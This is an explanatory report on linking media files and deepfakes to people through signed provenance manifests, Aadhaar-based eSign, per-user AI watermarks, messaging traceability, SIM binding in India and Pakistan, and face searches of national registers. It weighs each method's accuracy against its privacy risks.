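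The Controller of Certifying Authorities' *e-authentication guidelines for eSign* (2021) limit the certificate's life to 30 minutes. That is long enough to sign a tax form, but people may want to check a news video years later. A trusted time-stamp, which proves that the signature existed at a certain moment, would solve this, but Meera's app would have to get one within the half hour. Meera would also need an internet connection to authenticate, so if police had cut off mobile data at the market, she could not sign until later.

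The scheme still needs some engineering work. An eSign provider can return a raw signature or one in PKCS7 format, but the assertion in step 7 needs COSE. An app could repackage a raw signature as COSE. However, eSign creates the certificate only after the app has submitted d, so the scheme would fail with any format that includes the certificate in the signed data. Validators would also have to recognise India's certifying authorities, because C2PA's default trust list is not meant for certificates issued to people.

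### What the signature proves

If every check passes, a viewer learns that someone passed an identity check as Meera Joshi and approved this exact file. Many people may share her name, and the certificate does not show which of them signed, because the fields that the guidelines add for eSign are the name and the response code, not the Aadhaar number.

The response code therefore links the signature to the signer's identity. The eSign provider must keep the evidence behind each signature for at least seven years. This includes an application form with the signer's name, date of birth, address, phone number and photograph, and the last four digits of the Aadhaar number. An investigator, but not an ordinary viewer, could use the code in the file to request that form from the provider.

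The signature does not show that the scene is real. Meera could sign a staged or AI-generated scene in the same way. The signature also does not show that she filmed the clip, since someone else could remove her manifest and sign a copy under their own Aadhaar identity. Both signatures would be valid, and only the time-stamps would suggest who had the video first. A camera that signed the footage at capture would give better evidence of where it came from.

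Viewers also can't learn anything about an unsigned fake of the same event from the signature on Meera's video. A forger who wants to stay hidden doesn't sign, so this kind of link mostly helps people who want to be recognised as the source.

Meera also has to trust her app. She could read a contract before signing it, but P is a list of hashes, and nobody can tell by looking whether they belong to the right video. A dishonest app could show her one clip and submit the hashes of another. The link in step 3 would help only if it led to the video and the provider checked that the video matched the hashes. The eSign specification does not require the provider to do that.

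The single-use key addresses one weakness of provenance systems, which is that a forger can steal a long-lived signing key. NPCI, which runs India's retail payment systems, argues that deleting the key after signing prevents any misuse of the certificate. But a thief with Meera's phone and access to her one-time passwords could still have a new key made in her name, so the risk shifts from the key to the identity check. Whether linking provenance to national IDs would catch the makers of fakes depends heavily on how often criminals use stolen identities.

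India also offers longer-lived certificates. According to the Controller of Certifying Authorities, ordinary certificates last one to three years, with the key on a hardware token. The 2021 guidelines added a version in which the provider stores the key and the signer unlocks it with a six-character PIN. Either would let Meera sign many videos under one certificate, so viewers could see that the same Meera Joshi had signed them all. But a thief who obtained the token or the PIN could sign fakes as her until somebody revoked the certificate.

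### Identity assertions

The container in step 7 already exists as the identity assertion of the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), the optional extension to C2PA for signing by name. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a study for the World Privacy Forum, reports that CAWG first met in February 2024, a month after C2PA removed identified humans from its core specification.

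An identity assertion can carry a signature backed by an X.509 certificate, as in Meera's case. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source tools for the standard, recommends this method for large organisations such as news publishers. For individuals, it describes a second method that relies on an intermediary called an identity claims aggregator.

The aggregator first collects and verifies evidence of a person's identity from social networks, identity-checking companies and similar sources. Each time the person makes a file with a compatible tool, the aggregator issues a credential for that file alone. The credential lists the verified identities and when the aggregator checked them. It can include a government document, a social media account, an employer, a website or a cryptocurrency wallet.

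The software developer Tim Bray went through this process with Adobe's Lightroom photo editor. In *More C2PA* (2025), he describes a photograph that validators displayed as "Produced by Timothy Bray". Adobe had verified his name through his LinkedIn account. LinkedIn relied on Clear, a company that speeds travellers through airports, and Clear had checked a government document. Bray had to supply photographs of his passport to open the Clear account (*C2PA Investigations*, 2025).

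A viewer of that photograph has to trust Adobe, LinkedIn and Clear in turn. The viewer also sees different details depending on the validator. Of the two browser extensions Bray tried, only one displayed his LinkedIn and Instagram accounts.

The same route can already start from Aadhaar. In India, LinkedIn's verification went through the company HyperVerge and DigiLocker, a government-run wallet for official documents, and required an Aadhaar number and an Indian phone number, according to Business Insider's *LinkedIn introduces ID Verification feature for Indian users* (2023). Adobe's Content Authenticity app accepts LinkedIn's verification, according to the trade site Social Media Today. An Indian photographer who used both could therefore publish a picture with a name that rests on an Aadhaar record. This may be the closest existing link between a national biometric ID and a media file.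 The link is voluntary, and the file need not contain any Aadhaar data.

The reliability of a valid credential depends on its issuer. In *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, the Content Authenticity Initiative warns that anyone can create an issuer identity and sign credentials with it, so software that trusted every valid signature would let an attacker claim to be anybody. Its library treats aggregators as untrusted unless the developer has put them on an approved list. An Indian validator could limit its list to aggregators that check Aadhaar.

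The credential is also better evidence of a signer's identity than of their role in making the content. Yakoa (2025), a technology company, argues that current statements deserve limited trust because people certify their own role, and proposes adding credentials from government bodies, such as the offices that issue driving licences in the United States. Signing is likely to include government ID systems in some form. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Kaye and Dixon that CAWG would probably accept Estonia's state-issued digital ID and phone wallets for signing.

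### A credential from a wallet

The Aadhaar app that India launched in January 2026 offers a third starting point, a signed credential that UIDAI has also suggested for social media badges. PIB's *New Aadhaar App dedicated to the nation* (2026), a government press release, lists hotel check-ins, cinema age checks and hospital visits as typical uses. The business or institution generates a QR code that requests certain fields. If the person agrees, it receives a signed credential and doesn't store the Aadhaar number.

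UIDAI's signature on the credential covers facts such as Meera's name and photograph, but not her video. If she pasted the credential into the manifest, anyone could copy it into a fake. To prevent this, UIDAI would have to include a public key in the credential, and Meera's phone would have to sign the statement P with the matching private key. A viewer could then confirm that the person UIDAI had named controlled the key used to approve the file.

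Early versions of the C2PA specification already let manifests include the verifiable credentials of people who had worked on a file. UIDAI's announcement lists no feature for signing media. For now, it might be more practical for Meera to show her credential to a newspaper, which would verify her identity and publish the video under its own signature. Readers would see the newspaper's name instead of hers.

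A wallet gives the issuer the least information. With eSign, UIDAI learns that Meera authenticated with a particular provider at a particular time, and the provider learns the description and hash of what she signed. An aggregator issues a credential for each file, so it can build a list of everything she signs. With a wallet, Meera can present a credential without contacting UIDAI, so UIDAI need not learn that she used it. She could also share some facts without her name, though proving who signed without naming them takes different cryptography.

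| | eSign signature | CAWG aggregator | Wallet credential with a signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into the manifest | Signature, short-lived certificate, time-stamp | Credential for that file, listing verified accounts or documents | UIDAI-signed credential and the holder's signature |
| What a viewer learns | Name, response code, time of signing | Name or accounts, who checked them and when | The fields the holder chose to share |
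| What the issuer learns | The provider learns who signed which hash; UIDAI learns of the identity check | The aggregator learns of each signed file | Possibly nothing after issuing the credential |
| Status | In use for documents | In use for media | In use for showing identity, not for signing media |

### When the file is re-uploaded

All three routes store the identity in the manifest, so a platform that removes the manifest also removes the identity. Bray complained in June 2025 that Bluesky and the Fediverse, a network of independent social media servers, were removing manifests from uploaded photographs. Michael Lampe of OpenAI told Kaye and Dixon that such removal was the main obstacle to making C2PA systems work together.

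C2PA's remedy is a durable Content Credential, in which the signer stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and a watermark or fingerprint links the media to that copy. Because fingerprints also match near-copies, C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found by fingerprint.

Even then, Meera's signature would apply only to the original file. If a platform compressed her video from 200 megabytes to 15, the recovered manifest would show that she had approved the larger file, but its hash would not match the smaller one, so the viewer would have to compare the two. A platform that supported C2PA could avoid this by adding a manifest that recorded the compression and listed Meera's version as an ingredient. The viewer would then have to trust that the platform had changed nothing else.

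Recovery also makes it harder to remove a signer's name from a clip. If a friend of Meera's removed the manifest to protect her before forwarding the clip, a stranger could still use a watermark to recover the manifest. C2PA leaves privacy rules to the companies that run the repositories.

### The dispute over naming people

C2PA treats naming a person as optional. Its *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* directs people and organisations that want to name themselves to CAWG's specifications. The manifest separates "created" assertions, which the signing tool makes, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere and which the tool's maker does not vouch for. Meera's app could list her identity as a gathered assertion, and its maker would then take no responsibility for the Aadhaar check.

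Many people in media want content to name the person or organization behind it. C2PA considers the identity behind a news item critically important to audiences. Parsons told Kaye and Dixon that one international media company's identity was the trust signal that mattered most to the people it served. Artists want credit for their work. Bray cares much more about who posted a picture than about which camera and lens took it.

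The main criticism is that the feature may not stay optional. Kaye and Dixon warn that companies could build products that override C2PA's privacy guidance, and they note that C2PA has acknowledged the danger. Its harms assessment describes a scenario in which a government issues digital certificates to all its citizens, who could then sign manifests with them. If the state did not limit its own surveillance, or if the law required journalists' identities to accompany what they post, the certificates could help "enforce suppression of speech". India's eSign could supply such certificates on demand to almost any adult with an Aadhaar number.

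C2PA responds that adoption is opt-in and that it has kept personal identity out of the core standard. This protects people from having their names added by default, but a standards body cannot stop a government from requiring the identity extension, and moving identity to a separate specification does not change what a manifest can hold. In C2PA's defence, a government that wants names can get them without the standard, as China does through verified accounts. But while police can ask a Chinese platform who posted a video, a name in a manifest is visible to any viewer, including an employer or a violent mob.

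Wondrasek (2026) raises a second objection in *C2PA Identity Assertions and the Privacy Risks of Content Credentials*, a guide on a software company's blog. When a person signs many files with the same identity, anyone who collects the files can link them. If some also contain locations and times, the collection becomes a record of the person's movements.

The standard allows for redaction, which Wondrasek finds limited. The manifest still shows what kind of assertion was removed, and copies already in circulation keep the name. Redaction would do little to protect Meera if she published under her own name and began receiving threats the next day.

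Critics also worry about people who decline to sign. Kaye and Dixon note that missing C2PA data can lower the trust that systems assign to a file, and Bray, despite C2PA's advice, writes that once credentials are widespread, people should probably be suspicious of a clip without them. If viewers come to treat missing names the same way, they would trust an anonymous witness less, even though the standard makes naming oneself optional.

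Groups that support provenance therefore tend to want it without requiring creators to be named. WITNESS (2025) urged the Indian government to protect privacy and anonymity in its submission on the country's draft rules. It recommended California's AI transparency law, which requires companies to preserve data about the systems that produced a file but guards against the spread of personal provenance data. *C2PA*, by the Indian non-profit CyberPeace, broadly supports the standard but cautions that linking media to its creators may endanger journalists and whistleblowers.

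Signing as an organisation partly solves this problem. A newspaper can vouch for the video by signing it under CAWG's organisational profile, and keep its reporter's name in its own files. This suits staff reporters whose editors will protect them. Meera is a freelancer, so she would first have to find a publisher willing to sign her footage. A trader who filmed the same clearance on a phone would be even less likely to find one.

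## Tracing a file to a person through accounts and SIM cards

People who make harmful fakes have little reason to sign them, so an investigator needs a way to trace a file without the maker's help, which phone numbers can provide. The file doesn't name its maker, but it contains a code that leads to an account with an AI company or a platform. The account is linked to a phone number, the number to a SIM card, and the SIM card to the identity check its buyer passed. In India and Pakistan, that check can lead to a biometric record.

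### The four steps

Suppose the maker of the fake finance minister video used a commercial video generator that marks its output with a code. Police read the code from the clip and ask the company which account it belongs to. If the company has a phone number for that account, they ask the mobile operator who held the number on the day the account produced the clip. The operator's file contains the customer's name and a record of how the operator checked their identity.

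| Step | Who holds the record | How long they keep it | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| File to account | AI company or platform | The company decides | The file has no code, compression has damaged the code, or a forger copied it from another file |
| Account to phone number | The same company | In India, at least 180 days after the account closes | The user signed up with an email address or shares a login |
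| Phone number to customer | Mobile operator | In India, at least two years for call records | The operator has reissued the number, or a relative bought the SIM |
| Customer to biometric record | UIDAI or NADRA | Generally for life | The customer showed another document or used a false identity |

Intermediaries in India must give the police information or help to verify an identity within 72 hours of a request, according to MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), a parliamentary answer.

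The second step is strongest for messaging apps. WhatsApp accounts require a phone number, and University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Important Information about WhatsApp and Privacy* says the app also collects a user's general location. An image generator may have only a user's email address. If a small company has built an app on someone else's AI model, the code may lead only to that company, which then has to identify the customer.

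Dates matter in the third step because Indian operators can reissue a disconnected number after 90 days. Police who ask who holds a number today may get the name of someone who had nothing to do with the clip.

Errors also build up along the chain. If each of the four steps were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 81% of the time. At 90% per step, it would be right about 66% of the time. These rates are illustrative, but a good watermark isn't enough by itself because the other steps can also fail.

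### Watermarks that carry a user's code

Most AI companies that use watermarks put the same one in everything they generate. This shows which service made a file, but not who used it. *SoK* (2024), a survey of AI watermarking, calls this model attribution and distinguishes it from user attribution, which requires a different message for each user. A service can do this by fine-tuning a separate version of the model for each person, which would be awkward with millions of users, or by using one encoder that can hide any string of bits.

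*Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company could trace an image to the user who generated it with a single encoder. When user i registers, the company gives them an n-bit code wᵢ and stores it in a database. The encoder hides wᵢ in every image that user i generates. To trace an image, the company runs a decoder on it, which returns an n-bit string that may contain errors.

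The company then compares this string with every code in the database and counts the positions that agree. If no code agrees in at least t positions, the company concludes that the image isn't its own and names nobody. Otherwise, it attributes the image to the user whose code agrees in the most positions.

### How many strangers would match

The decoder returns a string even for an ordinary photograph with no watermark, and that string could resemble somebody's code by luck. Suppose the company drew each code at random. A random code agrees with any given string in each position with probability 1/2, so the number of agreements follows a binomial distribution. For N users, the expected number whose codes reach the threshold by chance is

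M = N × Σ C(n,k) / 2ⁿ, summed over k from t to n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n.

For a national system, N could be very large. If India gave a 64-bit code to everyone with an Aadhaar number, n would be 64 and N would be 1.43 billion.

| Positions that must agree, out of 64 | Probability for one random code | Expected chance matches among 1.43 billion codes |
|---|---|---|
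| 59 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0006 |
| 58 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.006 |
| 55 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 |
| 50 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | about 5,000 |

At a threshold of 59, roughly one unmarked picture in 1,550 would match someone. That risk is small in a single investigation, but if a platform checked a million unmarked uploads a day, about 640 would match people who had nothing to do with them.

Lower thresholds matter because compression and editing flip some of the bits. Suppose a messaging app compressed the finance minister clip and only 50 bits of its maker's code survived. About 5,000 strangers would match at least as well. The closest stranger would usually agree in about 55 positions, so a system that picked the best match would name the wrong person. A system with a threshold of 59 would name nobody, which is a much less serious error.

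Lengthening the code to 128 bits, with the same proportion of agreement (100 of 128 positions), would cut the expected number of chance matches from about 5,000 to about 0.08. But a longer code is harder to hide and recover. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly when they lengthened the code from 64 to 80 bits with HiDDeN, an early neural watermarking method.

Investigators can also compare the damaged code with fewer people. If police suspected someone in a chat group of 1,000 members, they would expect only about 0.004 chance matches at 50 bits. A damaged code can therefore support an existing suspicion, but it's a poor way to find an unknown person in a whole population.

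A company could protect privacy by giving each file its own code, so that nobody could use the watermark to link a user's files. N would then be the number of files, and at 100 files per person, the expected number of chance matches at a threshold of 59 would rise from 0.0006 to about 0.06.

### Experimental results

Experiments by Jiang and colleagues suggest that user codes work well on lightly processed images. They gave each of 100,000 simulated users a 64-bit code and hid it in 100 images from a set made with Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E 2. They set the matching threshold at 90%, or 58 bits. When the images had no later processing, the system correctly attributed more than 94% of them even for the user with the worst results. Fewer than 0.1% of users had a rate below 98%.

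Nearly every failure was a missed image rather than a wrong name, partly because the team did not choose the codes at random. When a new user registered, an algorithm searched for a code as different as possible from all the earlier ones. Even the two most similar codes agreed in only about 50 positions, so a decoded string with at most six errors was still at least eight bits away from any other user's code.

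Average accuracy stayed close to 100% when they increased the number of users to a million. For 100 million users, they only calculated accuracy theoretically, and got a similar result under assumed error rates. They found almost no false detections in 1,000 unmarked images, but that sample is too small to reveal a rate as low as the 1 in 1,550 above.

The images were also only 128 pixels square, and the team left video and audio for future work, which is an important gap for clips like the finance minister's. JPEG compression made little difference until the quality setting fell below 40, when attribution got sharply worse and the images visibly degraded.

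Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem. An attacker with a copy of the decoder could reduce attribution to zero without noticeably harming the image. An attacker who could only submit images to the company's detector and see the results could also remove the code, but doing so badly damaged the image. Giving police forces across a country their own copies of the decoder would make a leak much more likely.

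A forger might also copy an innocent person's code into a new image. Some watermarks add nearly the same pattern to all of a user's pictures, so a forger can find the pattern by averaging many of them and then add it to a fake. Jiang and colleagues report that this attack works on several such methods but fails against newer ones, whose patterns depend on the content of each image. They consider forgery difficult without inside access to the system. If a forgery succeeded in a national system, police would trace the fake to the victim's phone number and identity record, and every later step would appear to confirm the accusation.

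The team responds to privacy concerns by saying that only the AI company or a designated authority needs to be able to trace a code. This hides names from the public, but the company and the authority could still trace everything a user had made.

### India's first-originator rule

Software that runs on the maker's own computer may not add a code to the file. Investigators can then try to trace the file back through the people who shared it. Rule 4(2) of India's IT Rules of 2021 requires large social media companies to help identify the "first originator" of a message. It applies to information connected with certain serious offences, which MeitY lists as threats to India's sovereignty, state security, foreign relations and public order, incitement to such offences, rape, sexually explicit material and child sexual abuse material.

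Only a court or an authorised official may issue an order, and only if no less intrusive method would work. The rule does not require the company to disclose the contents of any message. If the first originator is outside India, the first person to send the message within India counts as the originator. A woman in Kanpur who forwarded a clip from her cousin in Dubai could therefore become its legal originator.

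WhatsApp can't comply using the records it normally keeps. It encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipient's phones can read them. When someone forwards a message, their phone encrypts it again, so WhatsApp can't tell from the encrypted text that it is the same message.

WhatsApp sued the Indian government in May 2021. CPO Magazine's *Traceability* summarised the complaint as a challenge to rules that would require the company to get around its own encryption. The case was still pending in the Delhi High Court in August 2026, according to *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (Naregal, 2026). The article looks for guidance in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a 2024 judgment, not binding on Indian courts, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian demand that Telegram make encrypted messages readable.

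WhatsApp and the government disagree about how many people the rule affects. *What is 'traceability' and why does WhatsApp oppose it?* (Swastik, 2021) summarises WhatsApp's position: to trace one message, it would have to trace every message. The government replied that it would need tracing only for unlawful content. These statements can both be true, because even if the government looked up very few messages, WhatsApp would have to record something about all of them, since nobody knows in advance which ones the government will ask about.

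### Tagging and hashing messages

In 2019 V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, suggested to the Madras High Court that every WhatsApp message could carry its originator's phone number. The app could encrypt the number so that only WhatsApp could read it, under a court order. Manoj Prabhakaran, a cryptographer at IIT Bombay, objected that a determined user could falsify the number and frame someone else.

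In 2021 Indian officials suggested using hashes. A simple version would work like this:

1. When someone sends a message m, the app computes its hash H(m).
2. WhatsApp stores H(m) with the sender's number and the time.
3. If police later find an unlawful message, they compute its hash and ask WhatsApp who sent that hash first.

The main attraction of this method is that WhatsApp would not need to read any messages. But the method works only for exact copies, so if a user trimmed a second from the fake minister clip, or saved it at a lower quality, the search would stop at that user. Someone could also avoid the record by using a modified version of the app that sent false hashes.

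WhatsApp, or a government with access to its database, could also hash a protest slogan and look for matches to find everyone who had sent exactly those words. Encryption would still protect long, unusual messages, but not ones that an official could guess.

WhatsApp argued that experts had determined that traceability breaks end-to-end encryption. *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021), a blog post by an applied cryptographer, examines that claim. Whether traceability breaks encryption depends partly on what the encryption is supposed to protect. Some forms of tracing may be compatible with encryption meant only to stop the company from reading messages, but tracing by definition defeats the purpose if encryption is also meant to stop the company from learning who first sent a message.

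Even a perfect tracing system would find only the first person to send the file on WhatsApp, who may have downloaded it from Telegram or YouTube.

### Binding messaging apps to a SIM

Tracing an account through its phone number assumes that the account's user still has the SIM. WhatsApp checks a number when someone registers, usually by sending a code in a text message. The app can then keep working on that phone after the owner has removed the SIM or the operator has disconnected it, so the number may be little help in identifying who is using the account months later.

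To close this gap, India's Department of Telecommunications (DoT) issued an order on 28 November 2025 requiring messaging apps that identify users by Indian mobile numbers to stop working unless the registered SIM is active and in the device. Web versions must log users out at least every six hours, and users can then reconnect by scanning a QR code, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The order originally gave companies 90 days to comply.

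The announcement named eight services: WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Snapchat, Arattai, Sharechat, Josh and Jiochat. Gupta and Gupta explain in *India's SIM-binding mandate* that DoT used the 2024 telecom cybersecurity rules, which cover "telecommunication identifier user entities", companies that aren't phone operators but use phone numbers to identify their customers. The definition could therefore cover more than messaging services.

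DoT's main concern is fraud. Prokerala's *SIM-binding rule* (2026) explains that fraud networks buy Indian SIM cards, use them to register messaging accounts and run the accounts from abroad. Vikaspedia's *DoT's Directions for SIM Binding in App Based Communication Services* says the rule is also meant to "ensure traceability", and puts India's losses from cyberfraud in 2024 at more than ₹22,800 crore (228 billion rupees). The rule extends a method that banking and payment apps already use to prevent account takeovers.

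SIM binding shows that the registered SIM was in the phone but, like a one-time password, doesn't show who was holding it. Mobile operators support binding, but the head of their industry association overstated what a SIM can show by saying that continuous linkage provides "complete accountability and traceability" (IANS, *COAI backs govt's SIM binding mandate for app based communication services*).

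Fraudsters could still get around the order by switching to foreign numbers, since it covers only Indian ones. It also allows roaming as long as the SIM stays in the phone, so a gang could take Indian SIMs abroad and keep using them there. That would at least leave roaming records with the operator, and keeping hundreds of active SIMs in hundreds of phones would raise the gang's costs.

The order would also inconvenience ordinary users. A traveller who swapped her Indian SIM for a local one would lose access to WhatsApp until she put it back. The Broadband India Forum, an industry group, argues that the order goes beyond what telecom law allows and raises questions of proportionality, according to Voice&Data's *Concerns grow as DoT issues SIM binding order for apps*. The Internet Society's *Signature to Open Letter to DoT on SIM Binding Directive* (2026) reports that the society's Delhi chapter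 signed an open letter asking DoT to delay the order and consult the public.

By October 2026, the deadline was 31 December. DoT planned to make SIM binding mandatory from 1 January 2027, according to *Govt to enforce SIM binding for WhatsApp, Telegram from Jan 1* (Kumar, 2026). *India Sets Dec. 31, 2026, Deadline for Messaging App SIM Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that official statements still gave different instructions about when web sessions must end.

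WhatsApp, which has more than 500 million users in India, had not complied with the SIM-binding rule by mid-November. *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the minutes of a 16 November meeting between the company and a government panel on cyberfraud. WhatsApp offered to apply SIM binding only to "high-risk users", which it estimated at 3% to 4% of its Indian accounts, or roughly 15 to 20 million people. The panel rejected this, partly because it doubted that WhatsApp's own risk assessments would catch the full range of threats.

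The panel exists because the Supreme Court ordered the government to deal with "digital arrest" scams. In November the court also told WhatsApp and similar services to explain how they would prevent them, according to Anjum's *Supreme Court Directs WhatsApp And Other Intermediaries To Inform Measures To Prevent* (2026). Indians had reported 22,151 such scams in 2026 by the time of Kanchwala's report. That is about one for every 22,500 WhatsApp users, which supports the critics' view that binding everyone is disproportionate, although many victims never report and some lose their savings. As of 4 December, SIM binding was still due to start in January, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SIM Binding From January 1* (2026).

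None of these documents describes SIM binding as a way to trace photographs or video, but it would strengthen the link between an account and a SIM in any investigation, including one that began with a deepfake.

### The order to halt WhatsApp usernames

In late June 2026 WhatsApp began introducing usernames, which would eventually let people message each other without sharing their phone numbers. On 1 July the Indian government told the company to halt the feature in India until consultations finished and gave it three days to respond. South China Morning Post's *India orders WhatsApp to halt username feature over anonymity concerns* (2026) reports that similar concerns about anonymity had contributed to a temporary block on Telegram a few weeks earlier.

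Indian officials worried that WhatsApp's username feature would enable impersonation and fraud. According to IANS's *India Halts WhatsApp Username Feature Over Impersonation* (2026), WhatsApp replied that it had reserved the names of public figures, government bodies and celebrities for their rightful owners, and that users would still need a phone number for an account. The government does not appear to have announced a final decision.

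WhatsApp usernames would hide a sender's phone number from the recipient, but WhatsApp would still have a record of it. Someone who receives a fake video from a stranger can now give the sender's number straight to the police, who can take it to the mobile operator. With usernames, the police would first have to get the number from WhatsApp. That would slow an investigation, but hiding numbers would also prevent an abusive ex-partner or a scammer from collecting them in group chats.

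### Biometric SIM registration in Pakistan

Pakistan links SIM cards to people much more firmly than India does. Indian customers can prove their identity to an operator with Aadhaar or other documents, so not every SIM is backed by a biometric check. In Pakistan, a customer gives their CNIC number and scans a finger at the shop. The operator sends both to NADRA for authentication and activates the SIM only if they match. In 2015, after an attack on a school in Peshawar, the government also made existing customers verify their SIMs by fingerprint.

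As a result, operators hold a list linking each active number to a CNIC. If police in Lahore had the phone number linked to an account that posted a fake video, the operator could give them the CNIC, and NADRA could supply the holder's name, photograph and family tree. Pakistani law also requires service providers to keep traffic data, such as records of who contacted whom and when, for at least a year.

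The telecom regulator wants to add face and iris scans to the fingerprint check, according to Biometric Update's *Pakistan expands biometric data collection in telecom sector* (2025). The plan is part of a wider policy to unify identity databases under NADRA and other agencies. The extra scans would make it harder to register a SIM with a copied fingerprint, but they would not help if the registered customer then sold or lent the SIM.

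The earlier steps are no stronger in Pakistan than elsewhere. Police depend on AI companies and messaging services, most of them foreign, for the account records that reveal a phone number. Pakistan also does not appear to have an equivalent of India's SIM-binding order, so someone could register a WhatsApp account with a fingerprint-verified SIM in Karachi, throw the SIM away and keep using the account from another country.

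## Searching the national database for a face or voice in the media

Investigators can sometimes link a file to a person by searching the national register for a face that appears in it. This requires no code, account, phone number, manifest or watermark, so it can work on old footage, screenshots and clips that have passed through several messaging apps. However, it identifies the person shown, who may have had nothing to do with making or posting the file.

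### How a face search works

Suppose a bystander films a crowd burning a bus, and police want to name a man who appears for two seconds.

1. Software finds the faces in each frame, and an officer picks the clearest view of the man, called the probe image.
2. The software crops and straightens the face and converts it into a template, x.
3. It compares x with the stored template yᵢ of every person i on the register and gives each pair a similarity score, s(x, yᵢ).
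4. It sorts the scores and returns a ranked list of candidates.
5. An examiner compares the probe with the photographs on the list and chooses one person or nobody.

The operator decides before searching whether candidates must meet a minimum score. NIST (2021), the American standards agency that tests this software, calls a search with no minimum score "investigation" and one that returns only candidates scoring above a threshold T "identification". An investigation search returns a full list of candidates even if the person sought isn't in the database.

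*Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, defines two kinds of mistake an examiner can make. The examiner makes a false positive identification by choosing the wrong person, and a false negative identification by overlooking the right person when their photograph is in the database.

A voice search would follow the same steps with a recording, but neither Aadhaar nor NADRA's register appears to hold voice samples to compare it with. India could start collecting them fairly easily, because the Aadhaar Act lets regulations add other "biological attributes" to the fingerprints and iris scans it names.

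### Counting the wrong matches

Searching N records with a false match rate of f is expected to return N × f wrong matches, or about 1,430 for Aadhaar if f is one in a million. Even if the search also returns the right person, a candidate picked at random has only about a 1 in 1,431 chance of being that person.

Smaller databases produce fewer errors. Face Trace, which Punjab Police in Pakistan launched in 2023, searches a database of 18 million people, according to OECD's *Punjab Police Deploys AI Facial Recognition System for Criminal Identification* (2023). The table compares this database with the national registers and with a hypothetical list of 10,000 people whose phones were near the bus.

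| Records searched | Wrong matches if f is one in a million | Wrong matches if f is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar, 1.43 billion | 1,430 | 1.4 |
| NADRA, 200 million | 200 | 0.2 |
| Face Trace, 18 million | 18 | 0.018 |
| People near the scene, 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

A higher threshold lowers f, the chance of a wrong match in each comparison, but it also makes the software miss more true matches. To keep the chance of any wrong match in a search of Aadhaar down to 1 in 1,000, f would have to be about 1 in 1.4 trillion.

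The formula gives an average, but errors are not spread evenly. They are more likely between brothers, and between people of the same age, sex and region, who often look alike. A bigger register also contains closer lookalikes, so a wrong top match from a national register will usually look more like the suspect than one from a town's register, which makes the examiner's job harder.

Police may then put the top candidate's photograph in a lineup and show it to a witness. If the candidate is innocent, the witness may still choose him, because the software selected him for his resemblance to the culprit. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) studies this situation (a "non-mated rank-one image" is a top-ranked photograph of the wrong person). It cites a 2026 count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests after police relied on facial recognition.

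### Accuracy in tests

The best software is very accurate on good photographs. NIST runs the main independent test of one-to-many search, and its largest evaluation uses a database of 12 million people. In 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed the right person in only 0.15% of searches at a fixed false positive rate, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 the biometrics company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

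Speed is not much of an obstacle either. ROC, an American vendor, reports searching 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware in the NIST test. If search time grew in proportion to the number of records, a search of Aadhaar would take about three minutes.

These results don't transfer directly to a bystander's video. NIST's test covered 12 million people, less than 1% of the number enrolled in Aadhaar, and its photographs are mostly much better than video frames. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes the main set as "reasonably well controlled" portraits, but NIST later found stray images in its data, including profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the subject. Every algorithm's miss rate fell after NIST corrected for them. Footage of a crowd contains many more such distractions.

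*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) used synthetic faces to measure how poor image quality affects facial recognition. Blur, turned heads and low resolution increased both false positives and false negatives, and the errors fell disproportionately on marginalised race and gender groups. The highest false negative rates were about 20 times the highest false positive rates, so a bad image most often causes the search to miss the right person. But a false positive rate that looks small in an experiment can still produce hundreds of wrong names in a search of a national database.

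Some police officers have tried to improve bad images themselves. The same paper cites a case in which an officer pasted facial features from high-resolution pictures onto a blurry photograph of a suspect before searching, so the software would have been matching a face that partly belonged to other people.

### Why a deepfake leads to the victim

Face search is much less useful for deepfakes, because the face in a deepfake usually belongs to the person it harms. If police searched the register for the face in the fake bank announcement, they would get the finance minister, whose name they already knew. If the fake were a sexual video of a student, the search would return the student's name and perhaps her address. It would not identify the performer whose body appears in the video, because the software has replaced their face. Similarly, a voice search on cloned speech would return the person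 whose voice was cloned.

If an AI tool invented the face, nobody in the database is a correct match, but a search in investigation mode still returns the people who look most like it. In a register of 1.43 billion people, some may resemble it closely. An investigator who doesn't know the face is synthetic could easily accuse one of them.

Fakes also make searches of real footage less reliable. Someone could paste an innocent man's face onto an arsonist in a genuine riot video. The search would return the innocent man with a high score, and a careful examiner would confirm the match. Police therefore need evidence that a clip is unaltered before they search for anyone in it. A valid manifest signed by the camera would help, although most bystander footage doesn't have one.

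### Alerting people to fakes of themselves

A platform could instead use face matching to help the people shown in fakes. People who wanted protection would enrol their faces with the platform, which would compare them with faces in new uploads and alert them to possible matches. Such alerts would make the Danish proposal to let people demand the removal of realistic imitations more useful, since people can only object to fakes they know about.

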